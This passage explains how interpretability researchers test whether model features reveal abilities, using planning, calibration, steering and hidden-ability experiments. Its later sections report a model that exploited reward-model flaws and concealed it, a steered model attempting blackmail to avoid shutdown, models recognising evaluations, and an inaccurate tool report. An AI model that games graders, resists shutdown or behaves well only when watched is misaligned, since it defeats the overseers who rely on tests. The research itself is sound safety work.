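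MLP layers are particularly prone to this problem. Each one in GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so many patterns of neuron activity can't affect the output. A trained direction can combine one of these patterns with another that is normally inactive. The researchers argue that the residual stream is less vulnerable, and Che and Li made all their edits there.

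Wu and others dispute this interpretation of the GPT-2 result, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). For a more general account, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of trained directions with that of copying the whole residual stream at the same place. Copying requires no training, so it shows what the model's own state can do there. In six small models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places.

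Editing one direction can move the answer more than editing the whole state. If the edits are small enough for their effects to add up, this happens when editing the rest of the state moves the answer the other way. For example, if the direction moves the answer by 3 and the rest moves it by −2, the whole state moves it by only 1. The usual training method rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the model's natural change instead of maximizing the effect, most of the excess effect disappeared.

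This error has the opposite effect to self-repair. It can produce high scores for something the model doesn't use, so it can't explain the low scores of the entity features. It is a bigger concern for high scores, such as the 0.89 for installing the Llama direction. That direction is a difference between averages, and nobody trained it to change answers, so the error is less likely but still possible. The error is also less likely, but possible, for SAE features.

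Copying the whole state is a useful check, but a misleading direction can pass it. In the three-unit network, copying all three units changes the output from 1 to 5, just as copying the misleading direction alone does, so the check doesn't reveal the problem. When a researcher copies everything, the misleading direction's effect is canceled by the direction that sets the difference between the first two units, which would change the output by −4.

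A more specific check is to remove the part of a direction that can't affect the output and repeat the test. If the model uses the direction, this should make little difference. In the GPT-2 layer, removing that part reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the residual stream, where they had independent evidence that the model uses the information. A similar check there reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Copying the whole residual stream had an effect of 123.6%, so even a direction the model seems to use can have an exaggerated effect.

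## How one feature fits into the computation behind a task

A model can depend on a feature across many prompts and still lack the ability that the feature's label suggests. Most tasks take several steps, and a feature usually contributes to only one of them. Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but gives a different answer when a researcher switches off its "Texas" feature. The feature is part of how the model answers this question. But a model that couldn't name any state capitals might use the same feature to say which state Dallas is in, and the feature doesn't help a model name the capital of the state containing Oakland.

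A capability also has to cover a range of cases. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The feature makes an answer ending in 5 more likely. Only 2% of sums pair a final 6 with a final 9, if all final digits are equally common. Even for those sums, the model needs other features that estimate the size of the answer, here about 92, to reach 95.

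The feature covers only 2% of sums, but it is active in many settings. These include a table of astronomical measurements and a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model reuses one step of addition in very different contexts. Showing that the model can add would also require evidence about the other steps and the other 98% of sums.

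### From features to circuits

To find out what each feature contributes, researchers look for *feature circuits*, sets of connected features that together carry out a computation. An *attribution graph* maps such a circuit for a single prompt, with arrows showing how much each feature raises or lowers the activation of later features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

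Replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model* that is easier to interpret but copies the original imperfectly. On prompts that an 18-layer model got right without being very confident, the best replacement chose the same next token only half the time. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt, adding back whatever the transcoder missed and keeping the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, fixed at the original's values. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may compute it differently.

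The size of an arrow is the source feature's strength multiplied by a weight, which measures how strongly the source's output affects the target's encoder. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows, and the feature is active if that sum exceeds its threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the same target. They contribute 2 and 1.2, for a total of 3.2. If the threshold is 2.5, "say Austin" is active only when both other features are active.

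The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows between points. Researchers prune about 90% of the points, which loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, and then group similar features by hand.

In Haiku's graph for the Dallas question, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

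Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from the question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This replacement is especially useful evidence about the wider task because it shows that the second step also works for another state. Similar replacements worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

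These graphs show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small", an important link between the features for antonyms and those for "large" seems to work by changing attention, so the graph misses it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) addresses part of this gap by calculating from the weights how a feature affects the next attention layer. A feature can change which tokens the model attends to without promoting any recognisable word. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features clearly promoted a coherent group of tokens, although the share depends on the thresholds used. A feature whose promoted tokens look meaningless may therefore still have a precise role.

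### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The study's strongest evidence about a capability concerns poetry. Because Haiku writes one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues expected it to improvise rhyming couplets, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. They gave it the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

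They then traced the graph backwards from "rabbit". Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the model wrote any of the second line. These word features then promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of that line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model much more likely to end the line with "habit", and injecting a "green" feature could make it end with "green". The researchers also tried steering at each token in turn, and only steering at the newline had an effect. This makes it unlikely that steering simply raised a word's probability wherever it was applied.

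The features also affected words in the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which suit an ending such as "a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different lead-in that suited "habit". When the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For instance, a poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green".

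These results support the claim that, in some couplets, Haiku represents a possible last word before it starts the line, and that this representation can influence both the last word and the words leading up to it. They don't show how often Haiku plans. The 70% is the success rate of an intervention, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or Haiku may not have planned.

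The experiments show that the rest of the computation responds to these features at the newline. They don't measure how much an unedited line depends on them, because the researchers steered negatively with "rabbit" and a transcoder feature is never below zero on ordinary text.

The evidence for planning is that the "rabbit" feature was active before the line began and that later parts of the computation used that early activation. Without this information, finding the same feature in a public collection would show almost nothing about whether the model plans. The "green" feature fires on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, and a model that always improvised would probably have features for common words too.

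Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their case studies "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but don't guarantee that it operates in others. The published examples are a biased sample of successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. A graph that shows no planning is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't plan.

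### The same task in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence from Haiku consists of a few persuasive examples from a model whose weights are not public. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a planned rhyme, they took the difference between the mean activations for first lines with one rhyme and those for first lines with another, then used it to steer the model at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model.

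Maar and colleagues tested whether the rest of a couplet's second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete the remaining text. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" had originally ended in "trick". All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning is universal.

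In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion about Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They count a word as planned only if the model's representation of it causes the model to write both a suitable context for the word and the word itself. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but this wouldn't count as planning because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

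When the researchers strengthened features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models used that rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, they rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the steered lines suited the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. In most of the circuits the researchers examined, features for the approaching end of a line caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyme, which produces good couplets with little planning.

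The disagreement may come partly from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model chose its last word, which could hide differences between the lines leading up to that word. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so only the wording of the second line could make the rhyme more likely. Their test is more sensitive to small effects, but scoring above chance is a low standard for planning.

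Qwen3 14B did plan ahead in a simpler task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because the next word would be "accountant". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. In smaller models that had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the corresponding features by five helped correct the choice. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held the model's other features fixed, so the "accountant" features mostly worked through later features that choose the article.

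Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, using different circuits for different tasks. Maar and colleagues similarly found that the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. A feature involved in planning a rhyme is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan in general.

The same information can also have different roles in different models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the newline token in the largest Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models they tested. When they replaced the model's state at that token with its state from a couplet with another rhyme, Gemma 3 27B produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The contrast is clear,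 although the experiment used only five pairs of prompts and Gemma's success rate varied from 40% to 90% between them.

### Two features for green

Two features in one model can also look alike but have different roles. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two cross-layer transcoder features that both fire on the word "green" and promote words related to it. Both were active on the same token when the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

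The two features differed in their *downstream features*, the later features they raise or lower. The feature that changed the answer connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connected mainly to features for hex codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The second feature therefore played a role in a different task from the one its label would suggest.

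Anthropic tested whether information about downstream features would help in similar cases. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the right one. The score was (right feature's rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

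| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most active passages | 0.457 |
| Passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Adding downstream features to the standard information improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355 (lower is better). In a group of five, that would move the right feature from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4, while guessing would give 3. With only ten groups, this modest gain could easily change in a larger study. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

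The poor results with the standard information matter more for anyone who relies on labels. Even a strong model given each feature's most active passages and promoted tokens did little better than chance at picking the feature that affected the answer. The groups of features were deliberately difficult, but the problem also arises in safety testing. Anthropic steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with several features related to desperation in a scenario where it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one made it attempt blackmail. That feature connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it.

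### A task with a known circuit

Researchers can test features more strictly when they already know roughly how a model does a task. One such task is *indirect object identification*, which GPT-2 performed when it chose between Mary and John in the earlier example about backup heads. The model has to find the name that occurs twice and write the other one. Earlier research had traced the circuit of attention heads involved. Three facts matter most to this circuit: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first.

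Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made a feature for each possible value of these facts. The feature for "the next name is Mary", for instance, is the average activation on prompts where Mary is the answer, minus the average over all prompts. They then approximated each activation as

activation ≈ overall average + next name + repeated name + order

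These features are *supervised*, because the researchers specified what each one should represent. They served as a standard for judging SAEs, which had to find their features without that help. The comparison had three parts:

- *Sufficiency*: the researchers replaced activations in the circuit with the reconstruction and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained.
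- *Necessity*: they deleted the reconstruction, leaving only the overall average and whatever the reconstruction had missed, and measured how much of the preference disappeared.
- *Editing*: they exchanged features to change one fact, such as the next name from John to Mary, and checked whether the model predicted the same token as it did with activations from a real prompt containing the change.

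The supervised features did well on sufficiency, necessity and editing. SAEs trained on text from the task also did well on sufficiency and necessity. The simplest SAE design was much worse at editing, but newer ones, especially TopK SAEs, came close to the supervised features even when the researchers could remove only one feature and add one. They did best when the researchers chose features by how close the edit brought the activation to the desired one, without considering what the features seemed to mean.

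The SAEs trained on general web text did badly on sufficiency and necessity, and the simple ones were also worse at editing. Yet many of their features had clear meanings in this task, with F1 scores above 0.8. Public SAEs are usually trained on similarly broad text, so they may have the same problem. An SAE can contain well-labelled features for the right names and still leave out much of what the model needs to choose between them.

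The sufficiency and necessity scores apply to whole reconstructions at groups of attention heads, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that any single feature was necessary or sufficient. The task is also unusually simple. Researchers built its sentences from templates and knew in advance which facts to look for, and they understand few of the capabilities that people worry about this well.

### Concentrated and distributed capabilities

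Some capabilities may have no single important feature. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

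Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, looked for SAE features that affect calibration on multiple-choice questions. They selected 300 features, partly by how well each one's activity predicted errors in the model's confidence, and ablated them one at a time. The average change in calibration error was 0.0125 percentage points. Half the features changed it by between −0.005 and 0.028 points. For comparison, one model in the study had a calibration error of about 22 points on a standard benchmark.

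Small individual effects can add up. If all 300 features had the average effect and their effects didn't overlap, ablating them together would change calibration error by 3.75 points. Miao and colleagues amplified groups of 50 to 300 of the most helpful features, but this didn't help and often made things worse. This suggests that these features don't offer an easy way to improve calibration, but it doesn't show what ablating the whole group would do.

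A probe trained on the whole activation worked much better. Miao and colleagues used its predictions to adjust the answer probabilities, which roughly halved calibration error on average. The activations therefore contain useful information about correctness that no single feature captured. However, the adjustment happens outside the model, so its success doesn't show that the model itself uses this information.

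The results for attention heads were similar. In one model with 960 heads, no single head predicted errors in confidence well, and it took 526 of them to account for 80% of the total predictive signal. This makes a single "calibration head" unlikely, although the model may not need all 526 heads, since some may carry overlapping information.

Rhyming is more concentrated, but even there the important units work in groups. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the outputs of one, two or three attention heads at the newline had almost no effect on the rhyme, so someone who tested only single heads would have concluded that none of them mattered. Replacing five produced the other rhyme in 46% of completions, and a more targeted version of the test raised this to 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. In Gemma 2 9B, two heads accounted for 59–93% of the effect of steering in the four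 couplets that Maar and colleagues examined.

A single feature is most likely to be important where a computation depends on a simple choice, such as which state a city is in, which word should end a line, or which language to answer in. The feature only has to represent that choice because other parts of the model handle the other steps. Capabilities are more likely to be spread across many features if they combine many weak clues, as calibration seems to, or need different knowledge for different cases, as addition by final digits does. The reasoning features that failed their label tests would also fit this pattern, although those tests couldn't establish it. These are educated guesses from a few tasks, and a better analysis tool might find one simple unit where current tools find many.

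A feature may not be the main reason for a model's choice, even if suppressing it changes that choice. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit known biases in *reward models*, the automated graders used in training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Suppressing features for these biases changed its answer to vegetables. But the graph showed that those features contributed only weakly to the original answer, and that most of the support for chocolate came from ordinary recipe features. From the suppression result alone, a researcher could easily have mistaken the bias features for the main mechanism.

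## Features as evidence of abilities a model does not display

Looking inside a model adds almost nothing when a developer can test an ability directly, for example by asking for a sonnet. Internal evidence adds most when behaviour is a poor guide to ability. A developer may have trained the model not to show the ability, an evaluator may have prompted it badly, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently than in ordinary use. In these cases, the model may fail a test despite having the ability, and researchers can try to bring the ability out by changing the model's activations.

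### The argument from elicitation

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of mathematics problems, and 60% after researchers add one fixed vector to its residual stream. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and takes up about 8 kilobytes, while the weights take up about 16 gigabytes, roughly two million times as much. Solving the problems requires knowledge of algebra, notation and many facts. Very little of that could fit in the vector, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

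Steering with a vector can show that a model has an ability even if the model never uses that vector's direction on ordinary text. To show that the weights can solve problems when steered, it is enough that steering produces solutions and that the experiment includes the usual steering controls. This is the relevant claim for a developer who worries about what people could do with a copy of the weights. The claim that the model solves problems *by means of* a certain feature needs tests at the strengths the feature naturally reaches.

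Even if most of the computation is in the weights, a steering vector might supply a missing piece. Suppose a model adds correctly except that every answer comes out one too low. A vector that raised each answer by one would make every sum correct. Nearly all of the computation is in the weights, but the unsteered model never gets a sum right. Whether the model can add depends on whether overwriting activations is an acceptable background condition, which Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability leaves open.

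### Whether the vector carries the answers or only a style

An eight-kilobyte vector is tiny compared with a model, but it can be large enough to store the answers to a test. A whole number below 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the answers to 500 problems would fit in about 625 bytes. If researchers trained the vector on the test problems, its size alone wouldn't rule out memorised answers, so they would need to test it on new problems.

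*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes how to train such vectors by reinforcement learning while the rest of the model stays fixed. The model attempts each problem several times, and training adjusts the vectors to make the correct attempts more likely. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) report in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that training a vector at every layer can match the performance of full fine-tuning. They also trained a vector at only one layer at a time, using one collection of mathematics problems, and tested each vector on six other benchmarks. At many layers, the single vector recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning.

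*Label-free steering* (2026) trains steering vectors without correct answers, using a reward that comes entirely from the model's own attempts, so any gain can't come from an answer key.

A vector might also change only the style of the output. Sinii and colleagues found something close to this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. No later layers process it, so it can only shift the scores of output tokens, and its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word. Replacing the vector with "To" at the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The prefix helped whether the model always chose its most likely token or sampled at random, so the gain didn't come only from less random sampling. In Llama 3.1 8B the effect was weaker, and the favoured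 word was "Step".

This vector mainly affects the model's choice of opening word, so calling it a reasoning feature would be a mistake. But the result strengthens the claim about ability, because a change of style that raises accuracy on new problems has brought out an existing ability. With the opening word "To", which contains no mathematics, the original model solved many problems that it would otherwise have got wrong.

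The objection is more serious when researchers measure style itself. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) counted words associated with backtracking, which means abandoning one line of reasoning to try another. A direction computed from a base model's activations made the reasoning version of the model produce more of these words, but it did not have this effect on the base model. Someone who had found only the direction could easily have credited the base model with the ability to backtrack.

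### Steering base models to reason

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. A *thinking model* has had further training to write out long reasoning before it answers. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training teaches new operations, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, or mainly teaches when to use operations the base model already has.

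The researchers first trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 features, on activations averaged over each sentence of a thinking model's reasoning. Each feature represented a category of reasoning step. When they retrained one SAE with five different seeds, 93% of the features matched on average, far more than in the large SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared.

The SAE's own directions might not affect behaviour, so the researchers trained a new vector in the base model for each category. Adding this vector made the thinking model's next token more likely.

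They then built a hybrid. The base model writes the solution while the thinking model reads along. Wherever the two would choose different tokens, the thinking model's activations determine the category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. A small network sets the strength. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

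The researchers compared nine pairs of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In four pairs, developers had trained the thinking model directly from the base model with reinforcement learning. Recovery in these pairs averaged about 76% across three sets of mathematics problems. In another four, developers had used *distillation*, which trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. The paper reports an average of 11% for these, although its results for the three sets of problems average about 8%. The ninth model, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

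The clearest comparison is between three thinking models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the results were:

| Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B (reinforcement learning) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B (distillation) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B (both) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

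Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that they might instead have failed to find the right vectors for the distilled models, which would explain the low recovery. Although average recovery was high for reinforcement learning, the two larger models recovered only 49% to 60% on the two harder sets of problems.

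"Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When" also argues that a few vectors, applied occasionally, carry too little information to produce correct answers. A rough count suggests they could carry enough. A choice among 15 categories can carry almost 4 bits. If the hybrid model steers 12% of the tokens in a 500-token solution, it makes 60 such choices, which could carry more than 200 bits, while a three-digit answer needs about 10. The thinking model has processed the whole solution and may well have computed the answer, so in principle it could pass the answer on through these choices.

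The table is better evidence against such a leak. The hybrids for R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B steered almost twice as many tokens as the one for ORZ-32B but recovered about a quarter as much of the gap. If the interventions mainly leaked answers, steering more tokens should have recovered more of the gap. Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs are also evidence against a leak. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets, and choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

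These experiments support the claim that the base models can carry out many of the steps when something else selects the kind of step. They don't show that a base model can reason equally well by itself, since deciding when to check a result is arguably part of reasoning. The evidence also comes from a set of trained vectors used together, so it gives little support to a claim about any one feature in an ordinary SAE.

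### Abilities that training hides

Fine-tuning can make a model stop displaying an ability without removing it. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with small models whose abilities the researchers had chosen. They trained one model to count letters in a string, almost always the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one, but it became bad at reporting the number of *a*'s.

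The researchers searched for neurons whose removal would improve performance on the original task. After gentle fine-tuning, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and lowered accuracy on *b*. The reasoning is similar to the argument about vectors. Deleting a few neurons can't teach a model to count, so the ability to count must have survived fine-tuning. The researchers call the small transformation that fine-tuning added a *wrapper*.

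A more realistic test used models that wrote short stories. Fine-tuning first trained the models to stop writing plot twists, and retraining then taught them to write twists again. The control was a model that had never seen a twist in its original training. Some of the fine-tuned models still wrote many twists before retraining, so the fairest comparison is with the two that had fallen to 12%, the same rate as the control. After 30 steps of retraining, twists appeared in 44% and 56% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 81% and 69%, compared with 44%. Nearly all the percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, but the losses during retraining showed the same pattern.

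Jain and colleagues define capability generously. A model has a capability if a simple linear readout from some layer gives the right result for every input in the relevant range, whether or not the rest of the model uses that information. Their experiments with deleted neurons and retraining are therefore more convincing than the readouts alone, because in those experiments the model itself produced the behaviour again. Stronger fine-tuning sometimes did more lasting damage, so a developer can't assume that every suppressed ability is still intact.

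An ability can also be hidden because a model hasn't yet learned to connect it to prompts. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) followed image generators during training and tested them on combinations of concepts, such as gender and wearing a hat, that were missing from the training data. Changing a model's internal representation of a concept produced the right images consistently from about 6,000 training steps, long before ordinary prompts did. An unusually emphatic form of prompting also worked early, so evaluators could have found the ability without access to the model's internals, but only by trying more than the obvious prompt.

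### Recognising a test

Safety evaluators face a harder version of this problem when a model can detect that it is being evaluated. Good behaviour in the test may then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a misalignment rate of 0%, but that the model was also far better than its predecessors at noticing tests.

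Anthropic's researchers took the activations on a prompt saying the model was in a test, subtracted those on a prompt saying it was talking to a real user, and steered against the difference. Sonnet then seemed to stop treating the scenarios as tests, so the researchers could run their evaluations again. The method needed neither an SAE nor a detailed account of how Sonnet recognised tests. The experiment also shows why a perfect score of 0% can be uninformative, since a model that behaves well only when watched would get the same score as one that always behaves well.

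Sonnet often mentioned the test, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The trained NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

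In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. The NLA's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

That sentence is the NLA's wording, and NLAs often get facts wrong. Given a passage about a Korean dynasty, for example, one may name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. The NLA may also be biased towards text that sounds like thinking, because before its main training it learned from summaries by another Claude model, which was asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point.

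To measure awareness across many conversations, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each one and flagged any conversation where at least one description referred to an evaluation. This rule is sensitive, but each token checked adds another chance of a false flag. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, the rule would flag about 5% of ordinary conversations. It flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

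Nobody can look up whether Opus believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved as it should when they made that belief more or less likely:

- They compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. A commentary on the method, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, gives rates of 26% on a coding benchmark and under 1% on real traffic.
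- They steered Opus towards or away from the idea of being tested, using a difference between two prompts. The rate rose or fell as predicted on all six evaluations they tried.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a casual request from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same every time, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

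The comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts both change the text, so they would also give these results if the activations only recorded that a question looked like a benchmark. Steering avoids that problem, but the added vector comes from a prompt about being tested, so the NLA may simply describe what the researchers put there. Together, the checks make it very likely that Opus's activations carry information about whether a conversation is a test, but they are weaker evidence that Opus acts on that information.

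A separate experiment shows that an NLA can pick out information that does affect behaviour. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but its hidden instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. Its tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear when they used Anthropic's public service.

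### An ability and a belief on one occasion

The claim that Opus can recognise tests is about reliability over many cases, not about whether it took a particular conversation for a test. The flag rates of 26% on the coding benchmark and under 1% in real use support this claim, because they make a flag at least 26 times as common on the benchmark. In an equal mixture of the two, more than 96% of flagged conversations would be tests. Opus may also recognise many of the tests that the NLA did not flag. On the blackmail test, Opus voiced suspicion in more conversations than the NLA flagged, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage where it did so.

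Researchers could also measure the ability by asking Opus afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But a correct reply wouldn't show what Opus had registered while answering, because the question could prompt it to combine clues it hadn't combined before. The reply might also be dishonest. To support a claim about a single run, researchers need evidence from that run. A single flag from an NLA is weak evidence because NLAs often get details wrong. A theme that recurs over many tokens is stronger evidence, especially if suppressing it changes what the model does next.

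Internal evidence can help explain a single answer. In one case, a user asked Opus to work out a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. Opus could have been lying about the tool or could have failed to notice its result, and the output alone doesn't show which. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers took this as a sign that Opus had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

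Researchers checked the rest of the explanation with an attribution graph. SAE features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the question, so it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, it relied more on that earlier answer than on the tool's result. The timing and connections of these ordinary features revealed something that the output did not show.

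### How laboratories use this evidence

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down into understandable parts and explaining how those parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Evaluators need more evidence from activations as written reasoning becomes less complete.

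Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems where they could measure progress. In Nanda's account, SAEs did well when researchers didn't know what to look for, but simple linear probes and steering vectors did better at detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind. That is a reason not to use an SAE feature as the final test for a named ability such as deception, even if a feature first suggested the idea.

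SAEs don't always help find ideas either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that, like the model that recommended chocolate for soup, exploited flaws in reward models, and that had also learned to conceal this. The agents had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably improve success in any condition tested. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model flaws. The choice of layer mattered for NLAs too, since one trained on a later layer described individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

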